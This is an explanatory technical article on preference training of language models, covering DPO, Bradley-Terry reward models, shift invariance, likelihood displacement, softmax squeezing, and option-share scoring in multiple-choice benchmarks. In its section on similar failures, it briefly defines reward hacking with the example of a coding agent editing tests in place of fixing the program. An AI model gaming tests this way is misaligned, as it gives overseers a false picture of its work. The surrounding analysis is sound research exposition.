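# How relative training objectives are met by lowering the alternatives

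## Background: training a model on comparisons

In preference training, one stage of building a language model, people or other models standing in for them pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. Developers then train the model so that the better answer outscores the worse one. This target is a relative objective, which means it depends only on how one item compares with others, through a difference, a share or a rank. Leaderboards that rank models against each other are also relative, as are some forms of reinforcement learning. An item can do well on a relative objective because it got better or because its alternatives got worse.

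### Probabilities, token by token

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A logit can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities: if token $i$ has logit $z_i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With only three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. They add up to 11.11, so the probabilities come out at about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Each is a share of one total, and the shares always sum to one.

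The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $y_t$ its $t$-th token, $y_{<t}$ the tokens before $y_t$, and $T$ the response's length in tokens. The model, which the reinforcement learning literature calls a policy, is $\pi_\theta$, and $\theta$ is its parameters, the adjustable numbers, often billions of them, that training changes.

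Such products get very small. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about $6 \times 10^{-61}$. Researchers therefore work with the natural logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, and the same response has a log-probability of about −139. A log-probability is at most zero and has no lower limit. A good long answer usually has a very negative log-probability because there are so many other ways to phrase it. Changes and differences in log-probability matter more often than the value itself. A drop of one unit makes a response about 2.7 times less likely.

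Developers choose a loss $L$, a number that should be low when the model does what they want on the training examples. The gradient of the loss is how fast it would rise if each parameter increased slightly. Each gradient step moves the parameters $\theta$ a short way in the opposite direction, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta L$, where the learning rate $\eta$ scales the step. Training repeats this many times on different batches of examples. Because the same parameters produce every response, a step computed from one answer also shifts the probabilities of other answers, including ones that aren't in the data.

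### Supervised fine-tuning

A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Developers usually address this first with supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect prompts with good responses and train the model to reproduce the responses. The loss for one example is the negative log-probability of the response, $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. Lambert (2026) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this is the pretraining loss with different data and settings. Developers leave the prompt tokens out of the loss so that the model learns to write answers and not user questions, and they typically use a learning rate ten to a hundred times smaller than in pretraining.

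This is an absolute objective. The loss on an example falls only if that response becomes more likely. Other responses lose probability as a side effect, since the total probability is fixed, but no term in the loss specifically penalizes any of them.

### Preference pairs

Each item of preference data consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y^+$ (often called "chosen" in the literature) and a rejected response $y^-$. "Preferred" means only that the response is better than the other one shown. Lambert points out that both responses may be correct, or both wrong. Annotators often give finer judgments than a binary choice, for example on an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers commonly reduce these to a binary label before training. For mathematics, developers can create pairs without annotators by matching a correct solution with an incorrect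 one.

The main reason to ask people for comparisons instead of scores is that people are bad at scoring consistently. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on human judgments of paired video clips, each one or two seconds long. They chose comparisons because they had found it much easier for people to compare consistently than to score consistently. With 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, they taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. To test the two kinds of target without human error, they also fitted one learned reward to comparisons and another to the true scores. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the scale of the true rewards varied so much. On Atari, neither was consistently better.

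In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk with 100 people each, and randomly assigned each participant to give either numbers or pairwise choices. They then converted the numbers into choices so that the two groups' error rates could be compared. Direct comparison was faster and had a lower error rate in all seven tasks. For distances between cities, the error was 17% with comparisons and 46% with numbers, and the median times were 84 and 305 seconds. For rating advertising taglines, the errors were nearly equal, at 29% and 31%. But a comparison yields only one bit of information and a score can yield several, so by their analysis comparisons are better overall only when their noise is low enough to make up for the difference.

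However, *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that preferences inferred from people's ratings disagreed with those taken from rankings in 58% of comparisons, so the choice of format affects which answer counts as preferred. The advantage in consistency also may not carry over to AI judges. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues took answers that a language model had rejected and rewrote them to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The model's preference flipped in about 35% of cases when it compared the two answers side by side, and in about 9% when it scored each alone.

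Whitfill and Slocum (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, where they prove that no algorithm using only comparisons can always find the most preferred model. Correcting a medical error and improving a turn of phrase each count as one win, so the data cannot settle how to trade one against the other. They propose asking annotators how much they would pay for the better answer. They collected over 25,000 such judgments from five people, who reported that each took roughly 6 to 10% longer than a plain comparison. This data is still relative, because the annotator puts a price on the gap between two responses and the loss fits the difference between their scores to that price. It captures the size of the gap but not how good either response is.

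### From comparisons to scores

To train on comparisons one needs a rule that links them to numbers. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a score $r(x, y)$ and sets the chance that a judge prefers $y^+$ to $y^-$ at

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y^+)}}{e^{r(x,y^+)} + e^{r(x,y^-)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

where $\succ$ means "preferred to" and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. This is a softmax over two items. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of three gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues liken it to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two ratings predicts who wins.

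A reward model is a network that learns these scores. Usually it is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and response. Its loss on one pair is

$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y^+) - r_\phi(x,y^-)\big)$$

with $\phi$ for the reward model's parameters. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and 0.05 when the preferred response leads by three. Only the difference enters, so the comparisons leave the overall level of the scores undetermined, and Christiano and colleagues shifted theirs to an average of zero before using them.

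In the classic form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model near its starting point. The quantity to maximise, averaged over prompts, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

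The first term is the average reward of the model's own responses. The second term penalizes the model for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy from before preference training. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model has moved as the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the model's own responses. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

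### Direct preference optimization

This procedure involves several models and a good deal of sampling. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, rests on a short piece of algebra. For any reward $r$, the model that maximises the penalised objective has a known form:

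$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

That is, take the reference probabilities, multiply each by a factor that grows with the reward, and divide by $Z(x)$ so that they sum to one again. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. But one can take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \left( \log Z(x) + \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right)$$

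The $\log Z(x)$ term depends on the prompt and not on the response. The Bradley-Terry formula contains only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels. Now put the trained model $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, and let $u(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be a response's log ratio to the reference model. The DPO loss is then

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta u(y^+) - \beta u(y^-)\big)$$

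This loss has the same form as the reward-model loss, with $\beta$ times the log ratio to the reference model in place of the reward. The expression in the large brackets is the margin, the score of the preferred response minus the score of the rejected one.

Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −50 and the rejected one −48. Training starts from a copy of the reference model, so both log ratios are zero, the margin is zero and the loss is 0.69. Later, the log-probabilities are −47 and −58. The log ratios are then +3 and −10, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the margin is 1.3 and the loss is 0.24. Ten of the thirteen units of difference between the log ratios came from lowering the rejected response's log-probability.

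The gradient of this loss has two parts, one that raises the log-probability of $y^+$ and one that lowers that of $y^-$. Both are multiplied by the same weight, which is large while the model orders the pair wrongly and shrinks towards zero as the margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues describe DPO as making preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely, which is right about each part alone. But a training step applies the sum of the two parts to one shared set of parameters, and the algebra does not guarantee that both changes happen.

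Most of DPO's many successors keep its basic form. Gaikwad (2025), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, writes the common pairwise form as a loss on the margin between two scores, whatever the scores are. Ten of the 33 methods in that analysis, including DPO, are algebraically the same objective.

### Where the responses come from

The loss formulas don't specify which model generated the responses in each pair. Data is on-policy if the model being trained generated it, and off-policy otherwise. In reinforcement learning, "on-policy" strictly means generated by the current version of the model, the one about to receive the next update. Lambert explains that people who work with preference pairs use the term more loosely, to include responses from an earlier stage of the same model or from closely related models.

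The original DPO recipe is loosely on-policy, since people label pairs of responses sampled from the reference model. Many users instead train on a public dataset of responses from other models. When the source model is not available, Rafailov and colleagues advise first fine-tuning on the preferred responses and using the result as the reference model, which reduces the mismatch between the reference model and the data. Either way, the pairs usually stay fixed while the model changes, so responses typical of it at the start may not be typical later. Online versions of DPO address this by sampling and labelling new pairs during training.

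It is still unclear how much this matters. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the beginning, some of their agents learned to avoid losing points in the video game Pong but not to score any, and played endless volleys. But the developers of two recent open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, took their preferred responses from a large Qwen 3 model and their rejected ones from a very small one. Their reasoning is that the contrast within a pair matters more than which models wrote it.

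In supervised fine-tuning, the loss on an example falls only if the response becomes more likely. The DPO loss falls when the margin between the preferred and rejected responses widens. This happens if the preferred response becomes more likely or the rejected one less likely, but also if both become less likely and the rejected one falls further. Lambert reports that both often do fall with DPO, an effect called likelihood displacement. Developers turned to comparisons because they wanted better answers and people find comparing easy, but the loss rewards only a wider margin.

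## Why a relative objective leaves the absolute level free

The argument that a model can meet a relative objective by making the alternatives worse has four steps:

1. The objective depends only on the difference between two scores.
2. Raising the preferred response and lowering the rejected one by the same amount therefore improve it equally.
3. Lowering is often easier, because a log-probability has a ceiling at zero and no floor.
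4. If the preferred response falls too, nothing in the objective brings it back.

Steps 1 and 2 are algebra. Steps 3 and 4 depend on the model and the data.

### Two training runs and a shift

Suppose DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ starts from a reference model that gives the preferred response a log-probability of −120 and the rejected one −125. Here are three ways in which training might end:

| | Preferred | Rejected | Margin | Loss |
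|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −120 | −125 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Run A | −110 | −150 | 3.5 | 0.030 |
| Run B | −150 | −210 | 5.5 | 0.004 |
| Run C | −150 | −190 | 3.5 | 0.030 |

In run A, the preferred response became about 22,000 times as likely as before. In run B, it became about ten trillion times less likely, but the rejected response's likelihood fell much further. Run B therefore has the lower loss, so anyone choosing between the two runs by loss would pick it.

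Run C is run A with both log-probabilities lowered by another 40, and the loss is exactly the same. In general, if $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the two scores, then for any constant $c$

$$L(s^+ + c,\; s^- + c) = L(s^+,\; s^-)$$

This property is called shift invariance. To give each preference method a unique form, Gaikwad had to remove the free constant by requiring that the scores sum to zero. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) calls the property "likelihood underdetermination" in the case of DPO.

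The free constant in a reward model does little harm as long as developers only compare scores for the same prompt. Scores of 103 and 101 rank two answers just as 3 and 1 do. But the absolute level matters in a language model, because its log-probabilities determine what it writes.

One might expect the reference model to pin the level down, since DPO measures every change against it. It doesn't, as a rearrangement of the margin makes clear:

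$$\beta\big[(\ell_\theta^+ - \ell_\theta^-) - (\ell_{\text{ref}}^+ - \ell_{\text{ref}}^-)\big]$$

Here $\ell^+$ and $\ell^-$ are the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, under the trained model ($\theta$) or the reference model (ref). The reference model's gap, $\ell_{\text{ref}}^+ - \ell_{\text{ref}}^-$, never changes during training. In the example it is 5, the gap between −120 and −125. The reference model therefore sets the gap from which training starts, but it doesn't keep either response at its old probability.

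*C-3DPO* (Asadi, Han et al., 2025) describes the problem as one equation with two unknowns. It replaces the usual target, in which the preferred response should always win, with a softer one, such as odds of ten to one. The loss then has a minimum at a finite margin, which stops the gap from growing forever but still leaves the absolute level free. With $\beta = 1$ and reference probabilities of 0.02 for the preferred response and 0.01 for the rejected one, the loss is at its minimum whenever the preferred response is 20 times as likely as the rejected one. Probabilities of 0.1 and 0.005 satisfy this, with one up and the other down. So do 0.4 and 0.02, where both rose, and 0.001 and 0.00005, where both fell. The two probabilities can't add up to more than one, which limits how far they can rise together, but they can both fall arbitrarily close to zero.

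### Is lowering really easier?

Lowering the rejected response's log-probability by one unit reduces the loss exactly as much as raising the preferred response's log-probability by one unit. The slope of the loss with respect to each log-probability has the same size, $\beta\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the margin.

When the rejected response is less likely than the preferred one, lowering its probability widens the log gap between them more than raising the preferred response's probability by the same amount. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) map the loss for reference probabilities of 0.4 (preferred) and 0.1 (rejected). Starting from those values, raising the preferred response to 0.41 widens the log gap by 0.025, while lowering the rejected one to 0.09 widens it by 0.105. The imbalance grows as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, where the loss reaches its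 minimum for any nonzero probability of the preferred response. Cho and colleagues conclude that the rejected response dominates training, but the map alone is not enough to prove this, because training adjusts the model's parameters and not the two probabilities directly.

The ceiling at zero matters most for short answers. A one-word answer with a probability of 0.4 has a log-probability of −0.92, so raising it can add at most 0.09 to the margin at $\beta = 0.1$. Nearly all of a large margin would have to come from lowering the rejected answer's log-probability. The preferred response in the two-run example is 120 units below the ceiling, so its log-probability could in principle rise much further.

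The log-probability of a long response is hard to raise because it is a sum over tokens. Raising a token's probability from one half to one adds only 0.69 to the sum, but lowering it toward zero can subtract any amount. Raising the sum by 10 therefore takes small gains at many tokens, while training can lower it by 25 by making a single token very unlikely.

Even so, training doesn't always lower the log-probabilities, and shift invariance by itself allows them to rise or fall. In *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models on comparisons of summaries. The log-probabilities of both responses rose in some runs and fell in others, but the margin widened either way. They trace this to the overlap between the two responses' gradients. When the overlap is large, both log-probabilities move in the direction set by the larger gradient.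 The rejected response often had the larger gradient, so both fell. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) also notes that DPO ignores absolute probabilities, but warns of the opposite result, a model that is overconfident in its preferred outputs.

### After the preferred response has fallen

In supervised fine-tuning, later steps push a training response back up if it loses probability. In DPO, that push is weighted by $\sigma(-m)$, which is 0.5 at the start, 0.029 at the end of run A and 0.004 at the end of run B. So by the end of run B, where the preferred response most needs raising, the push is about 120 times weaker than at the start.

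*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* combines this with catastrophic forgetting, a network's tendency to lose what it learned earlier while it trains on something else. Forgetting lowers the probabilities of both responses, and once the gap between them is wide enough, the loss does not push them back up. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports a joint decline of this kind in Pythia-410M, a small language model trained on Anthropic's public preference data, and calls it absolute drift.

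According to *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024), a model can reach the best possible DPO loss while giving almost no probability to any preferred response in the training set. The paper demonstrates this with a bag-of-words model, a toy model that scores a text by counting its words and ignoring their order. Suppose the preferred text is "the cat sat" and the rejected one is "the dog sat". They differ only in one word, so training keeps raising the probability of "cat" and lowering that of "dog". Eventually almost all the probability goes to "cat cat cat", and "the cat sat" becomes very unlikely. Real language models take word order into account, so the example shows only that the loss permits this outcome.

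On the other hand, some decline may be unavoidable. *MaPPO* (2025) recounts an argument by Rafailov and colleagues, which rests on the following identity:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big) \le 0$$

If the trained model differs from the reference model, it assigns the reference model's own responses a lower log-probability, on average, than the reference model does. If developers first fine-tuned the reference model on the preferred responses, as the original recipe recommends for off-policy data, those responses resemble its own samples, so their average log-probability should drop too. This prediction is less exact when the resemblance is weaker. The size of the drop also depends on how far the model has moved from the reference, so an average fall of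 30 units, as in run B, would mean an enormous change in the model.

*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) treats a fall in the probability of preferred responses as part of learning the task rather than as a defect. Preferred responses are often close to the responses to which the reference model already gives the highest probability. If the preferences reflect many qualities, such as style, helpfulness and safety, learning them may spread probability more widely and take some away from those responses. For general instruction-following, this explanation is a hypothesis.

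### When the options are closed

If there are only two possible answers, a relative objective does fix the absolute level. Suppose a model must reply "yes" or "no", so the two probabilities sum to one. Lowering "no" from 0.4 to 0.1 raises "yes" from 0.6 to 0.9. The gap between the log-probabilities determines both probabilities, so a better relative score always means the preferred answer has become more likely.

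With a third option, this guarantee no longer holds. For example, the preferred, rejected and unmentioned options could start at probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 and end at 0.3, 0.05 and 0.65. The preferred option started out as likely as the rejected one and ended up six times as likely, but its own probability fell by a quarter, and the unmentioned option gained the most.

Comparing all the options fixes the absolute level, at least at the optimum. With $K$ options, the comparisons determine $K-1$ independent gaps, and the last equation is that the probabilities sum to one. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO has a unique solution when the set of responses is finite and each response has some chance of being compared.

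Even when a loss has a unique best solution, lowering it doesn't always improve the model. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) constructs a case with three responses and two models. The first model has a DPO loss of about 0.59 and the second about 0.64, but the second wins more often against the original model. The first puts slightly more probability on the best response, but the second puts much more on the second-best response and much less on the worst.

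A language model that writes freely has an effectively open set of options. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{940}$ possible responses of 200 tokens, and a preference pair covers two of them. In the two-run example, the two responses start with a combined probability of less than $10^{-52}$, so a model can lower the probability of both without any visible effect on the total. The pair also contains no information about which responses gain probability.

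### Multiple-choice scores

A short list of options inside an open vocabulary is the usual situation in multiple-choice testing. In a common method, the testing software reads off the probability that the model would continue the question with each of the listed answers. It then divides by their sum:

$$\text{share of the right answer} = \frac{p(\text{right answer})}{\sum_i p(\text{option}_i)}$$

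Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.02 and the two wrong ones 0.02 and 0.01. The right answer has a 40% share of their combined probability. A second model gives them 0.01, 0.002 and 0.001, so the right answer's share is 77%, although its probability is only half as high. The second model is better at telling the three options apart but less likely to produce the right answer unprompted. Which of these matters depends on how people will use the model, but the share measures only how well it tells the options apart.

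*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) investigated how much these scores depend on the wrong options. It gives the example of a four-way question on which the right answer has a probability of 0.4. The model's top choice is correct if the other three options get 0.2 each, but wrong if one of them gets the entire remaining 0.6.

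They then tested five model families on twelve benchmarks to measure how closely the score on each question tracks training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. When the right answer's probability was divided by the sum of the probabilities of all the options, only 40% of questions had a correlation that high. Wrong answers generally gained probability along with the right ones as models grew, but for any given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

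Developers often use small, cheap models to choose training data, and later work asked which measure is more useful for this. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 collections of text and tested how well the small ones predicted which of two collections would produce the more accurate model with a billion parameters. On five of ten benchmarks, the plain probability of the right answer was a better guide at small sizes than accuracy or the share. Close to the target size, the order tended to reverse. The total probability of all the options, including the wrong ones, predicted about as well as the probability of the right answer alone, which suggests that for small models the measure partly reflects familiarity with the subject. The absolute measure did well here as a predictor of accuracy, which is itself a relative measure.

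In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) judged measures by whether they rise steadily during training, differ clearly from chance and rank models consistently. The right answer's own probability beat the other measures in 93% of comparisons for 26 models with two billion parameters each, and in 63% for three models with seven to nine billion. They tested the share only in Norwegian. For the smaller models it scored 0.51 on their scale from 0 to 1, while the right answer's own probability averaged 0.77 across languages. They acknowledge that a steady measure is not necessarily valid, and three larger models are a small sample. But both studies find that the right answer's own probability is most useful for small models and that its lead shrinks with size.

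The choice of wrong options can also change the result for a single model. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) changed only the content of the options and kept the models, prompts and scoring code the same. For one model, the correlation the paper uses to measure popularity bias went from −0.89 with one set of options to +0.19 with another.

A simple precaution is to report the sum that the division removes. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) calls this sum the option mass. Models in that study filled in a questionnaire with four possible answers per item, and the option mass was used to check how fully a model kept to the format. In the example above, the option mass is 5% for the first model and 1.3% for the second. When it is close to 100%, almost no probability falls outside the listed answers, so each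 answer's share nearly equals its plain probability.

### Similar failures with other causes

Reward hacking means scoring well in a way the designers didn't intend, for example when a coding agent edits the tests instead of fixing the program. Run B is an instance in a broad sense. But in a typical case of reward hacking, the worse behaviour gets the higher score, whereas in run B every label can be right. The judge did prefer the first answer, and the model does rank it higher. Run B therefore needs an anchor, which is anything added to the objective that makes the absolute level matter again, rather than better labels.

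Over-optimization of a learned reward is a more specific problem, in which a language model trained to maximise a reward model's scores drifts towards responses that the reward model overrates. These errors arise because the reward model is trained on limited data, and a more accurate reward model reduces the problem. Run B has no separate reward model, and its loss improves on the same pairs that people labelled. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) makes a related distinction within DPO, using "likelihood collapse" when the likelihoods of both responses fall and "likelihood over-optimization" when a model's own likelihood estimates improve but its performance does not. The two need different treatment, because raising the likelihood of preferred responses counters a collapse but could make over-optimization worse.

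Forgetting can occur in any kind of training. In supervised fine-tuning, which has an absolute objective, it mainly affects abilities that the data doesn't exercise, because the loss rises when a training example becomes less likely. With a relative objective, a preferred response can become less likely even while it is in the training data, without necessarily raising the loss. Forgetting can therefore lower the response's probability without training correcting the drop, because the loss is shift-invariant.

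Finally, developers sometimes want a response to become much less likely, as when the rejected response contains instructions for making a weapon. They may even want both responses to become less likely. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that DPO can do damage by making undesirable outputs more likely, and the preferred response is undesirable if it is only the better of two poor answers and the model already writes better ones. But a relative objective doesn't guarantee that the rejected response becomes less likely. Yuan and colleagues warn that the margin can widen while an unsafe rejected answer becomes more likely, if the preferred answer's probability rises faster.

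## What pushing down one option does to the others under softmax

When training makes one response less likely, the softmax and the gradient's effect on the logits determine which others become more likely. Both are easiest to follow for a single token.

### One step on four words

Suppose a model has to continue "To drink, she ordered" and gives "tea" a probability of 0.70, "coffee" 0.20, "juice" 0.09 and "milk" 0.01. A training step now lowers the log-probability of "milk". By the softmax formula, the log-probability of word $k$ is

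$$\log p_k = z_k - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Raising the word's own logit $z_k$ increases this at a rate of $1 - p_k$. Raising another word's logit $z_i$ decreases it at a rate of $p_i$, because the sum grows. A gradient step of size $\eta$ that lowers $\log p_k$ therefore changes the logits by

$$\Delta z_k = -\eta\,(1 - p_k), \qquad \Delta z_i = +\eta\, p_i \quad (i \neq k)$$

So the step lowers the logit of "milk" and also raises every other logit, in proportion to that word's current probability. With $\eta = 1$, the logits of the four words change by +0.70, +0.20, +0.09 and −0.99. The table gives the resulting probabilities, along with those for two other steps from the same starting point:

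| | tea | coffee | juice | milk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Lower "milk" | 0.803 | 0.139 | 0.056 | 0.002 |
| Lower "tea" | 0.595 | 0.280 | 0.113 | 0.012 |
| Raise "coffee" and lower "milk" | 0.523 | 0.407 | 0.067 | 0.003 |

The step lowers the probability of "milk" by only 0.008 but raises that of "tea" by 0.103. Most of that gain comes from "coffee" and "juice", even though only "milk" was penalized. If the step had changed only the logit of "milk", the probability of each of the other three words would have risen by about 0.6% of its value. "Coffee" falls because the gradient also raises the logit of "tea" much more than that of "coffee". Raising the logit of "tea" is an effective way to make "milk" less likely because "tea" makes up most of the softmax denominator.

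Lowering "tea" instead spreads probability out, and all three other words gain. For a small step that lowers word $k$, another word $i$ gains if

$$p_i > \sum_j p_j^2 - p_k$$

and loses if its probability is below this threshold. The sum of squares is 0.538 here. When the step lowers "milk", the threshold is 0.528 and only "tea" is above it. When the step lowers "tea", the threshold is negative, so every other word gains. The sum of squares is large when a few words hold most of the probability, which is usual in a trained language model.

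*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) calls this flow of probability to the already most likely option the squeezing effect. It proves that, for a softmax classifier with fixed input features, the penalized option's probability always falls and that of the most likely remaining option always rises. How the other probabilities change depends on where they started. In a simulation with 50 classes, penalizing the most likely class moved its probability mainly to three other likely classes. Penalizing a class with a probability of about 0.00001 instead made the most likely class's probability rise sharply and all the others fall, including those of the three classes that had gained before. When the starting probabilities were nearly equal, the lost probability spread evenly.

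The downward push on a token gets stronger as the token becomes less likely. The token's logit changes by $-\eta(1-p_k)$, which approaches $-\eta$ as $p_k$ approaches zero. By contrast, the upward push on a token in supervised fine-tuning fades as the model learns it, because $1-p_k$ shrinks as $p_k$ approaches one. DPO's weighting by margin doesn't at first reduce the push on responses that were already very unlikely before training, because every pair starts with a margin of zero.

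### Adding the preferred answer

DPO raises the preferred response in the same step as it lowers the rejected one, and with the same weight. For single-token answers this changes the result, so squeezing may not explain why preferred responses lose probability under DPO.

Suppose "coffee" is the preferred answer and "milk" the rejected one. Raising "coffee" changes each logit by $-\eta p_i$, plus an extra $\eta$ for "coffee" itself. Lowering "milk" changes each logit by $+\eta p_i$, minus an extra $\eta$ for "milk". The terms in $p_i$ cancel, which leaves

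$$\Delta z_{\text{coffee}} = +\eta, \qquad \Delta z_{\text{milk}} = -\eta, \qquad \Delta z_{\text{tea}} = \Delta z_{\text{juice}} = 0$$

With a step size of 1, "coffee" rises from 0.20 to about 0.41, and "tea" falls to 0.52. The preferred option's probability rises whatever numbers are chosen, because the step multiplies the exponential of its logit by $e^{\eta}$ and no other exponential by as much.

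Normalization alone therefore can't make a preferred single-token answer less likely under a paired loss if training can move each logit independently. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge the cancellation in an appendix, and Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), reaches the same result for a paired update. It is clearer to distinguish the "squeezing effect" from "likelihood displacement", although *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* treats them as two names for the same phenomenon. Squeezing is a mechanism that acts on probabilities when training lowers an unlikely option. It leads to displacement, the outcome in which the preferred response becomes less likely, only under further conditions.

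### Different contexts and shared parameters

Real responses are longer than one token. Ren's example is a preferred response that begins "I think" and a rejected one that begins "I don't believe". The two pushes on the shared "I" cancel completely. At the second position, the model chooses between "think" and "don't" in the same context, so the calculation for "coffee" and "milk" applies. After that, the contexts differ. Following "I don't", training only pushes "believe" down, and there is no upward push in that context to cancel the squeezing. Following "I think", training only pushes the preferred tokens up.

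This still doesn't lower the preferred response, because the squeezing happens in a context that only the rejected response reaches. It has to spread through the parameters that all contexts share. Ren and Sutherland describe this with a formula for how one training step on context $u$ changes the log-probabilities in another context $o$:

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid o) \approx -\eta\, A(o)\, K(o, u)\, G(u)$$

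$G$ is the push on the logits in the training context. For supervised fine-tuning, it is the predicted probabilities minus a vector with a one for the correct token and zeros elsewhere. $K$ is computed from the gradients of the logits in the two contexts and measures how strongly a change made for one carries over to the other. $A$ accounts for the softmax. In an experiment with handwritten digits, training a network on an image of a 4 also made it more likely to read a 9 as a 4, since the two look alike and $K$ between them is large.

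DPO has two such terms with opposite signs, one for the preferred response and one for the rejected. If the contexts are identical, the two values of $K$ are equal and the cancellation is the same as in the single-token case. Otherwise it is only partial. The analysis assumes that the relative sizes of $K$ stay fairly stable during training. Computing $K$ directly for a language model takes too much computation, so Ren and Sutherland checked the assumption with a lower bound.

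Within one pair, the upward push on the preferred response should usually outweigh the downward push from the rejected one, because $K$ is largest between a context and itself. Ren argues that the preferred response's probability falls because of the other pairs in the dataset. Each of their rejected responses affects it only weakly, but there are thousands of them.

A simplified calculation shows how that could happen. Suppose "coffee" is the next word of a preferred response, in a context that does not occur in the rejected response, and the four probabilities are the same as before. Raising the probability of "coffee" here changes its logit by +0.80 and that of "tea" by −0.70. The same training step includes 50 other pairs, each of which lowers "milk" in a similar context, and a tenth of each resulting logit change carries over to this one. Together, these pairs add 3.5 to the logit of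 "tea" and 1.0 to that of "coffee". The logit of "tea" therefore rises by 2.8 in total and that of "coffee" by only 1.8, so the probability of "coffee" drops from 0.20 to 0.09. With only 20 other pairs, it would have risen to 0.31.

The calculation leaves out any carry-over from the other pairs' preferred responses. Ren justifies this by arguing that upward pushes spread probability over many different tokens, while downward pushes all add probability to whichever tokens are already likely. This is the weakest step in the argument, because if the likely tokens differ from context to context, the downward pushes should partly spread probability out too.

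Ren trained a small model with a vocabulary of 16 tokens that predicts each token only from the one before. The preferred and rejected sequences were random and equally long. The predictions became flatter when training only raised the probability of the preferred sequences, but more peaked when it also lowered the probability of the rejected ones with equal strength. Pairing therefore doesn't remove squeezing once the contexts differ, even when the labels carry no information. The experiment didn't measure whether the preferred sequences became less likely.

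Shared parameters can also undo the protection for single-token answers, for example when the model represents the two answers so similarly that it can't easily move their logits apart. Squeezing can also happen outside DPO, since reinforcement learning lowers the probability of answers that score badly too.

### Tracking fourteen kinds of response

Ren and Sutherland looked for these effects in real language models. They trained Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion. The training data was 5,000 random preference pairs from either Anthropic-HH, a public set of dialogues with an assistant, or UltraFeedback, a set of instructions with AI-rated responses. During training, they repeatedly measured the average log-probability of fourteen kinds of response to 500 of the training prompts.

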